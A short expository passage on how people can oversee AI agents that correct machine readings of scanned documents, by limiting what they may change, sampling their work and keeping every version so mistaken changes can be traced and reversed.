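People could still decide what the agents may change and inspect a random sample of their work. They could let an agent correct a word when the scan clearly supports the new reading, and require it to mark the word as illegible otherwise. The project should keep the scan, the first machine reading and each later change. If a specialist then finds that an agent has been removing a genuine spelling, the project can find and reverse every instance of that change.
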